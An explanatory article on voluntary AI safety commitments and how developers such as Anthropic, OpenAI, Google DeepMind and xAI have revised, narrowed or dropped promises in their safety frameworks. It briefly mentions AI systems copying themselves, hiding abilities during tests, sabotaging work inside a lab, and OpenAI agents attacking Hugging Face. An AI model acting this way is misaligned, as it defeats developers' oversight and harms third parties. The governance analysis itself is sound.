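# How voluntary AI commitments are revised, withdrawn and disputed, and what earlier codes and pledges show

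## What counts as a voluntary AI commitment, and who can change it?

A voluntary AI commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do something that no law required when the developer made the promise. Most such promises concern the largest general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies promise to test these models before release, guard them against theft, or hold back a model that is too dangerous. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated a policy containing such promises in 2025. They found that most AI risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices legal requirements. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, describes the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments as the governance mechanism actually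 in operation for the most capable AI systems.

A commitment that is voluntary when made can acquire legal weight later. *What's In A Name?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Arnold & Porter, warns that such commitments can over time shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them.

### Four kinds of commitment

Commitments differ in who writes the text, and this largely settles who can rewrite it.

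A **safety framework** is a company's own published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published an early one, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has rewritten it several times since. The company writes its own promise and, for the most part, judges whether it has kept it.

In a **government-brokered pledge**, officials bring companies together and announce a common text and its signatories. The main example is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed initially, including some from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

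A **code of practice** is a written set of commitments that several companies can sign, and a public authority often helps to draft it. Some codes are backed by a law, including the code for general-purpose AI that the European Union published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but the duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, are mandatory. Signing gives companies a way to show that they meet those duties.

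An **endorsement** is a public statement of support for a text, by signature or otherwise, whether or not the endorser changes what it does. Open letters are the familiar form, and a less familiar one is the Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026, ten principles with Britain's King Charles III as their patron. Charles gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, then facilitated confidential discussions (IT-Online, *AI leaders get behind AI principles*, 2026) and published the resulting principles.

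Whether the companies endorsed these principles depends on what counts as support. LBC's *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats* (2026) reported that leading technology firms had agreed to them. Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), a secondary account that relies on the BBC and the PA news agency, adds that no company formally signed, and that royal sources treated help with the drafting and attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support. If that is right, the companies' endorsement consists of taking part, and the people they sent changed between meetings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended in September but not in December, when his company sent others. Anthropic sent its head of global affairs to the first meeting and its regional policy lead to the second, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse'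 of AI technology* (2026).

The table lists six texts by date. Two came from the White House, under different presidents. Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined in 2023, and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) covers the 2026 text.

| Date | Commitment | Kind | Who made it | Main content |
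|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Government-brokered pledge | Seven companies; eight more in September 2023 | Testing before release, cybersecurity, labels on AI-generated content, information about risks |
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Safety framework | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards as models become more capable |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Government-brokered pledge | Sixteen companies; others joined later | Published frameworks, risk thresholds, no development or deployment above them |
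| July 2025 | EU code for general-purpose AI | Code of practice with a law behind it | Model providers that choose to sign | Chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Government-brokered pledge | Six companies | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Endorsement | Companies that took part in the drafting; reportedly no signatures | Ten principles on human control, safety, honesty and fair shares |

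### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The companies commit to managing the risks of their frontier models, being accountable for doing so, and being suitably open about it with outsiders, including governments. The one task with a deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit in the series, held in Paris in February 2025.

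Paragraphs II to IV contain the core of what a framework must cover. Under paragraph II, a company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It explains how it chose the thresholds, gives specific examples of situations that would cross them, and monitors how close its models come. Under paragraph III, it describes the safeguards that will keep risk within the thresholds, such as changes to a model's behavior or tight security around unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Under paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold anyway, the company may continue to develop and deploy it only if the company assesses that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve this, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

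The Seoul text contains no threshold. Each company may define its own in terms of model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. One company could draw its line at a model that helps a novice grow a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps an expert laboratory design a new one. Both could have done what they promised in Seoul, although the second would release models that the first would hold back. Governments are involved in setting thresholds only "as appropriate", and the same qualifier applies to risk assessment before and during training. The closing notes require that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they do not specify who would make the assessment.

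The promises also cover only frontier models, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. That threshold rises whenever a rival releases a more capable model.

### The parts of a commitment

One can analyse any commitment by asking who makes it, what they promise to do, on what condition, by what date, who checks, and what follows a failure. The last sentence of Seoul's paragraph IV is a good test case because it is the strongest promise in the text. Under it, "organisations commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

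The announcement names those making the promise, and it is clear what they promise, which is to abstain from both development and deployment. This makes the clause a form of pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deploying AI models until the required safeguards are in place.

Most of the difficulty lies in the condition, because the company itself judges both where the threshold is and whether any safeguard could keep the risk below it. The condition is strict, though, in having no competitor clause, a term that makes a company's duty depend on what rival developers do. The wording therefore doesn't excuse a signatory whose rivals have already released an equally dangerous model.

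The clause sets no date and hardly needs one, because the duty begins whenever the condition holds. No one has the job of checking. Under paragraph VII, the companies will be publicly transparent about how they carry out their promises, except where this would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share the fuller details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence, so a company can satisfy the paragraph by reporting no outside involvement. The text has no sanction for failure, no complaints procedure and no rule for removing a company from the list.

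Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, sets three conditions for accountability: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification for it, and that body can impose consequences. The Seoul clause partly meets the first condition and does nothing to meet the other two. By contrast, Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, though he notes that his ratings are one analyst's judgments. The agency reviews devices before sale, publishes summaries of its decisions, keeps a database of adverse events, and can order recalls or withdraw a device's authorization.

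The same six questions have almost no answers for a line from the Dumfries principles that The National quotes: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." No named company promises anything here, and "share" could mean paying damages or issuing an apology. An outsider would find it hard to show whether a company had kept it.

Parties can also add missing terms after they sign. The White House Accord dates from 29 September 2026, and at a meeting on 3 December officials and the six companies added deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Who does the checking is still only partly settled, because the Accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

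### Revision, withdrawal, lapse and compliance

Several different things can happen to a promise after a company makes it, and news reports often run them together.

- **Revision**: the issuer replaces one version of the commitment (a numbered or dated edition) with another, and the commitment continues.
- **Withdrawal**: the issuer announces that the commitment has ended, or a signatory announces that it no longer stands by it.
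- **Lapse**: the commitment ends without notice, because someone deletes it, everyone forgets it, or its sponsor no longer backs it.
- **Compliance**: the company does what it promised, when the condition holds and by the date it gave.

These terms apply better to single promises than to whole documents. A company can publish a new version of its framework under the old title but without one of its safeguards. The company has then revised the document. It has also withdrawn the safeguard if it announced the deletion, or let it lapse if it didn't. Anyone who checks only whether the framework still exists will overlook the missing safeguard.

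Compliance also depends on which version of a policy is in force. If a company raises a threshold a month before its next model would have crossed the old one, it still complies with its policy when it releases the model, though people who relied on the earlier version have reason to feel cheated. A conditional promise can also go untested for years. A developer whose models never approach its thresholds keeps the paragraph IV promise by doing nothing, so its clean record is weak evidence of how it would behave if a model crossed one.

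A company endorses a commitment by declaring support for it and complies by doing what it requires. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the British government's AI safety institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). They had not withdrawn their endorsement. Whether their failure to give access was a breach or a delay depends on when access was due, and the two are very hard to tell apart when a pledge sets no date.

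### Who may amend, who must hear of it, and how a company leaves

A company can rewrite its own safety framework by whatever internal procedure it has chosen, and outsiders have no vote. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, required board approval for changes. Under the Seoul preamble, signatories whose approaches change will be transparent about it, "including their reasons, through public updates". The preamble sets no deadline for the update and does not require companies to publish it before the change takes effect. A company can withdraw by retiring its policy, although a Seoul signatory that did so without replacing it would have difficulty reconciling this with its promise to publish a framework.

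That preamble, which allows signatories' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve, can be read in two ways. Read literally, it covers the promise not to deploy above the threshold, which is in paragraph IV, so a company could drop that promise and remain a signatory in good standing as long as it explained why. On a stricter reading, only the methods may evolve, and the word "commit" in paragraph IV marks a promise that stays fixed. The parenthesis favors the literal reading, but the governments are less likely to have meant to announce a limit that any signatory could remove by publishing an explanation. The Seoul text does not name anyone to settle the question.

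The text of the **government-brokered pledge** also has no procedure for amending the pledge as a whole, and no exit clause. New wording would presumably need the hosts and the signatories to agree again. The list of names is easier to change. The landing page of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one update after publication, on 7 February 2025, when officials added more organizations. A company could announce that it was leaving, or it could stop acting on the promise and remain on the list. The commitments cover only models that match the most advanced ones, so a developer that falls behind its rivals has no obligations under them for its current models, even if it is still listed.

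The law sets more of the rules for the code of practice. The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for encouraging and facilitating the review and adaptation of codes. The office is also to aim for regular reports from participants on how they implement them. A company that stops adhering to the code still has the same duties under the Act, but it loses a convenient way to prove that it meets them and has to show this to the Commission by some other adequate means.

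An **endorsement** is the easiest commitment to change. The Ditchley Foundation published the Dumfries principles and could publish others. The king told his guests that the principles "are not, and could never be, the final word", so he at least seems to expect a successor. According to Freedom Bunker, the companies have no reporting duty under the present text, so they have no one to notify if they change their minds. If they never signed, they have no signature to withdraw, and a company that no longer supports the principles can decline the next invitation.

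## How do companies revise their AI safety frameworks?

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks since the Seoul summit, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects every public version that could be retrieved. The table draws on that collection for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company).

| Company and framework | Versions | How the company accounted for the changes |
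|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | 1.0 (19 September 2023), 2.0 (15 October 2024), 2.1 (31 March 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 to 3.4 (24 February to 8 July 2026) | Lists of changes or announcement posts; marked-up copies for 2.2 and for 3.1 to 3.4 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Beta (18 December 2023), 2 (15 April 2025) | A list of twelve changes |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 February 2025), 3.0 (22 September 2025), 3.1 (17 April 2026) | Announcement posts for 2.0 and 3.0; a list of changes for 3.1 |
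| xAI, Risk Management Framework (under a new title from December 2025) | Two drafts (10 and 20 February 2025), then 20 August 2025, 30 December 2025 and 30 June 2026 | None that Zhu could find |

### What a company publishes with a new version

Readers use the version number to identify a text and the effective date to see when it came into force. However, Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file without changing the version number. Most of the edits were trivial, such as the spelling of a contributor's surname. But when Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework in early 2025, it deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the best existing ones.

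Many companies also publish an account of what they changed. A changelog is the company's own list of changes, ideally with reasons, and a redline is a copy of the text that marks every addition and deletion. Changelogs vary in how informative they are. Meta stated clearly in 2026 that its response to high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft promised to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six, but listed this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". From that line alone, a reader couldn't tell whether the discussions had become more or less frequent. A redline shows the exact wording that changed, but it marks a corrected comma and a deleted safeguard in the same way.

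Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board that has no veto over them. Anthropic has to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it need not give outsiders advance notice. The officer also makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy, so its practical meaning can change without a new version. Google DeepMind is vaguer about the process. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, noted that the company leaves the review of updates to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without making clear whether these advise or oversee.

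### Six types of revision

Most revisions combine several kinds of change, so it helps to sort the individual clauses.

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | The wording becomes clearer and the duty stays the same | Anthropic, April 2026: the policy now states outright that the company may pause development even where no rule requires it |
| Recalibrated threshold | The level of ability that triggers a duty moves or changes form | Google DeepMind, September 2025: AI progress accelerating "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" became progress accelerating "from historical rates" |
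| Narrower scope | The framework covers fewer models, risks or attackers | Anthropic, May 2025: the company excluded two groups of insiders from the attackers it must guard against |
| Added competitor clause | A duty comes to depend on what rivals do | OpenAI, April 2025: the company may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Requirement turned into a goal | A duty becomes an aim or an option | Google DeepMind, September 2025: the company's written argument that a model is safe "will be updated" became "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
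| Change without explanation | The text changes and the company's account leaves the change out, or there is no account | OpenAI, April 2025: the company dropped its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access", and no changelog item covers it |

The first five types concern the change itself and the last concerns how the company reports it, so one revision can both narrow a framework's scope and be a change without explanation. Not every type weakens a framework, since a company can recalibrate a threshold downward so that its safeguards apply sooner.

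Companies often say that a revision "clarifies" their framework. A revision does more than clarify if it permits conduct that the old version prohibited. By this test, Anthropic's sentence about pausing is a clarification, because the company was always free to be more cautious than its policy required, but Meta's edit to version 1.1 is not.

### Anthropic's versions 1.0 to 2.2

Anthropic built its first policy around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which rise with the danger a model could pose. In version 1.0, the term covered both models and the safeguards around them. In version 2.0, it meant only the safeguards, and separate capability thresholds (stated levels of AI ability) determined when the company had to move to a higher ASL. Anthropic's models were under ASL-2 at the time of version 2.0.

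With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a review of its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls:

- It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, although one could read the policy as requiring an amendment first.
- Some of its tests lacked basic methods for drawing out a model's best performance, such as taking many answers and keeping the best one.
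- Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, a margin that the policy required so that further scaling would not carry a model over a danger line unnoticed.

Anthropic judged the risk minimal in all four cases. In three of them, it also changed the rule it had not met. It extended the interval from three months to six, resolved the ambiguity about the placeholder tasks, and replaced the sixfold buffer with "informal estimates" of how further scaling would affect results. In the fourth case, weak testing methods, it promised to track the gaps.

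Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because a three-month cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing well. This is believable, since the three extra days had gone into better tests. But a three-day overrun alone would justify only a short grace period, so the case for doubling the interval rests entirely on the argument about quality. The longer interval also lets improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, accumulate for twice as long before a full assessment. A separate trigger still applied when effective compute (a measure of the resources behind a model) increased fourfold. To Anthropic's credit, it disclosed the overrun, which outsiders would not otherwise have learned about.

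Version 2.0 also changed the first policy's broadest promise. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the relevant level. Under version 2.0, if Anthropic could not immediately implement the ASL-3 safeguards a model needed, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this as a weakening that Anthropic did not announce. But version 2.2 still required Anthropic to stop training a model that matched one needing ASL-3 security until that security was in place. Anthropic removed this requirement only in version 3.0.

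Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programs and split the threshold for automated AI research into two. It also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time the company developed models at the level below, such as defining the ASL-4 evaluations by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped the commitment because, in its view, thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

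The new promise covers more thresholds, but its deadline is later. The old rule required Anthropic to write the next test before it faced pressure to release a more capable model, whereas the new one lets it reconsider the thresholds when that model's release is already on hold until its safeguards are ready. The changelog at the end of the policy records both the dropped duty and its replacement, but the summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions only the replacement.

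### The insider exclusion of 14 May 2025

Anthropic's ASL-3 consists of a Deployment Standard, which limits what users can get from a model, and a Security Standard, which protects the model's weights from theft. The Security Standard does not have to protect against every attacker, and a footnote lists some of the exceptions. Before 14 May 2025, the only insiders the footnote explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In version 2.2, Anthropic widened the exception to insiders who are either sophisticated or state-compromised.

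The old wording excluded insiders from the standard only if they were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new wording excludes insiders who are either sophisticated or compromised by a state. Removing "highly" also lowers the level of skill needed for exclusion.

Under the old footnote, Anthropic's standard excluded only insiders who were both skilled and state-compromised. The new footnote excludes insiders who are either. The exclusion now covers a skilled engineer with no link to any government who plans to sell the weights to a criminal group, and an office worker with no special skills whom a foreign intelligence service is blackmailing. The standard still covers insiders who are neither skilled nor state-compromised. Anthropic called the revision minor. Its statement that others were not "explicitly" excluded before leaves some room for that view, since it could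 mean that the company had never expected its standard to stop them.

Anthropic first activated ASL-3 protections eight days later, on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It therefore had to meet the Security Standard only as defined in version 2.2.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that broadly defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they would not significantly change the risk. For automated AI research, it was concerned about sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which doesn't generally depend on theft.

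The point about sabotage is sound but limited. The point about weapons is weaker, because a single thief who put the weights online would give many people the unguarded model that Anthropic feared. Having few employees capable of the theft makes it less likely but no less harmful. The argument also doesn't depend on anything that happened in May 2025, since Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it had already sorted attackers into those the ASL-3 standard covered and those it didn't.

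The timing of the change has two plausible explanations. Anthropic was about to declare that it met the standard, so it may have read the clauses closely and noticed that its footnote required more than its own threat analysis supported. Or it may have expected to fall short of the old wording. The public documents can't settle this because they don't show whether its security would have passed under version 2.1. They do show that Anthropic disclosed the narrower scope on the day of the change, with a redline and a reason.

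### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), in December 2023 and called it a "living document". The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), came sixteen months later and concentrates on three "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability, including biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a system that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

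The new version covered some risks less firmly than the old one. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI placed other risks, including AI systems that copy themselves or hide their abilities during tests, in a separate group of "Research Categories". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that these are areas the company did not yet understand well or could not yet measure. In the beta, OpenAI had also committed to a workstream for finding new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues report that it no longer makes this commitment.

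OpenAI's clause on rivals responds to a worry that many developers share. It lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI listed the clause openly in its changelog.

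Other developers had similar terms. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, since it would then be adding little to the danger, and promised that if it did so it would press the US government for regulation. Google DeepMind added a comparable provision in September 2025. Stelling and colleagues report the concern that such clauses lower standards across the industry, because each company that lowers its safeguards also lowers the baseline for the rest. A single developer with no framework is enough to start this. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones go ahead. The clauses address that complaint, but each company decides for itself whether its rivals' conduct justifies invoking them.

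The changelog for the April 2025 update has twelve items but omits some changes. In the beta, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. Version 2 leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. Under a new footnote, also missing from the changelog, models that OpenAI distills, fine-tunes or compresses from a model below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

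Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) tentatively judges that the new version made more sense of how tests and safeguards fit together, and that it took the risk of misaligned models inside the company much more seriously. But the framework's sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so Stein-Perlman thought it wasn't much of a commitment.

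On 18 August 2026 OpenAI said that it was writing a third version of its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the existing one, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two events prompted the announcement. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company had early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It also began requiring a new form of monitoring for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the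 Hugging Face breach*.

These measures look stricter than version 2, even though OpenAI is rewriting its rules just as a model reaches them. Outsiders can judge the rewrite only when they can compare the texts. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI published early guidelines for documenting safety before a training run continues, and said that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". It had apparently not yet issued a replacement for version 2 by 18 November, when it described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

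### Google DeepMind and xAI

In September 2025, Google DeepMind presented version 3.0 of its framework as a strengthening and said that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. For example, in version 2.0 a model met the definition for AI research if it "can or has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress accelerated substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. In version 3.0, the model "has been used" in this way and progress accelerates from "historical rates". The revision removed the 2x figure, the baseline years and the word "can". Read literally, the new definition is met only once the acceleration has happened.

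Several safeguards became less specific at the same time. Version 2.0 listed the evidence the company would monitor after release, including misuse attempts and the results of continued testing, but version 3.0 has only the phrase "post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and merged two cybersecurity thresholds into one. Of the 32 material changes Zhu counted, 17 weakened or removed a commitment, 7 strengthened one and 8 were new. The announcement did not fully identify any of the 17.

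By contrast, Zhu found that the next revision, version 3.1 in April 2026, strengthened ten commitments, weakened six and added eleven. Of the revisions Zhu traced that came without a redline, this was the only one whose published account identified more than half of the changes. But the changelog covered eight of the ten strengthened commitments and did not fully identify any of the six weakened ones.

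xAI released drafts of its framework in February 2025 and a finished version that August. In the draft, it committed to having outside testers try to break its safeguards. In the August text it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, and this became "we may notify". The draft also had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities.

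xAI could fairly answer that a draft is a proposal, and that it was free to change it. It would have been easier to accept this answer if the company had explained the changes. It did not explain later ones either. Until June 2026, its criterion for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model lies. xAI then replaced this with a general statement that it would apply acceptance criteria to each risk. A model that lied 40% of the time would have met the old criterion, so it was hardly demanding, but an outsider could at least have checked it.

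### Have the frameworks become weaker?

Stelling and colleagues at the organization SaferAI were scoring twelve frameworks when xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs, so they could compare the old and new versions. Their rubric has 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs that process, with equal weight for each of these four areas. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't address and up to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

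xAI's scores fell on outside checks of its safeguards and tests, involvement of external auditors, procedures for escalating a problem, and sharing information with outsiders. Google DeepMind's fell on defining how much risk it would accept, defining its thresholds, monitoring whether its safeguards worked, and the internal bodies that could challenge its decisions. The comparison lists which scores fell but not by how much.

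Zhu followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. The study found that the revisions weakened, removed or relocated 230 existing commitments, about three-quarters of those that changed materially. The revisions also strengthened more than 70 and added 173 new ones, though a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta.

The companies were also less open about weakening their frameworks than about strengthening them. On a strict count, their accounts failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. If naming the general area of a change is enough, the figures fall to 33% and 30%, so the difference is mostly that companies described weakenings more vaguely. The coding deserves some caution because versions of Claude made the first pass and ran the reliability checks, and no person other than the author coded the texts. Claude's developer,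 Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study.

Both studies examine published text. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may strengthen its internal processes while simplifying its public text, or do the reverse, and that some changes may correct badly designed promises. Unless the company publishes a changelog and its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell these cases from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues think this ambiguity may matter most when a company changes its text close to a major decision about releasing a model. Anthropic's insider exclusion came eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and xAI removed its thresholds the month after it released Grok 4.

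## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause, and how has the new policy worked?

Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards. It had already loosened that promise before Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ended it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to publish plans, report on risks, and delay its work in a few situations that depend on its rivals.

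Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem that no developer can solve alone. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also said its old policy held risk to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did, which is a little stronger than the old text, since that already had a clause about competitors.

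### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 replaces the required safeguards for each capability threshold with two entries: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do, and what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
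|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model helps expert teams to make novel weapons of this kind | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise governments on detection | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
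| AI systems have the access and skill to sabotage important work | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in published reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
| AI systems automate or dramatically speed up research | Security research, central logs of AI development, alignment tests, better internal attacks on its own safeguards | A strong argument that covers theft by leading states, malicious insiders up to the chief executive, and models with dangerous goals |

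Anthropic's own plans differ more from the industry recommendations as the danger grows. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously. For automated research, it says it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced." The old policy had its strictest duties at the highest levels, although Anthropic had never fully defined them.

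The **Frontier Safety Roadmap** is a published list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them "public goals against which we will openly grade our progress" and says they are not hard commitments. The company may change the goals, but it promises to try not to make one easier simply because it can't reach it. It keeps old Roadmaps online, so outsiders can compare editions, and it has to report missed goals.

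Some goals are much easier to grade than others. One is to build an internal testing method that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than all the participants in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic could grade this by comparing the two sets of findings. Another goal is to pursue "moonshot" research into security. Anthropic wrote of launching such projects in its announcement, but of resourcing and completing them in the policy. It could meet the goal in the announcement by starting a project, which wouldn't necessarily make a model harder to steal.

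Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, setting out what its models can do, which safeguards it has, how much risk remains and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It promises either to maintain the safeguards it describes or to disclose any departure, usually in the next report. For example, it could drop a safeguard in March, disclose this in August and still comply, though it should make a strong attempt to keep lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

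The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it when a decision to go ahead rests largely on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger to what rivals' models already cause. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high, it must also explain how its safeguards compare with those of its rivals and what it has done to press for regulation. These rules make the collective-action argument harder to rely on, since the company has to make it in public and persuade more people inside.

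In an **external review**, outsiders read a Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic must arrange a review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge its conclusions. Anthropic began pilot reviews before it had any such model.

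### The three competitor scenarios

Appendix A of the policy contains the only remaining duties to delay. Each depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | Have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes that its lead is significant |
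| Competitors have strong safety measures | Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that it has contained catastrophic risk | Match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

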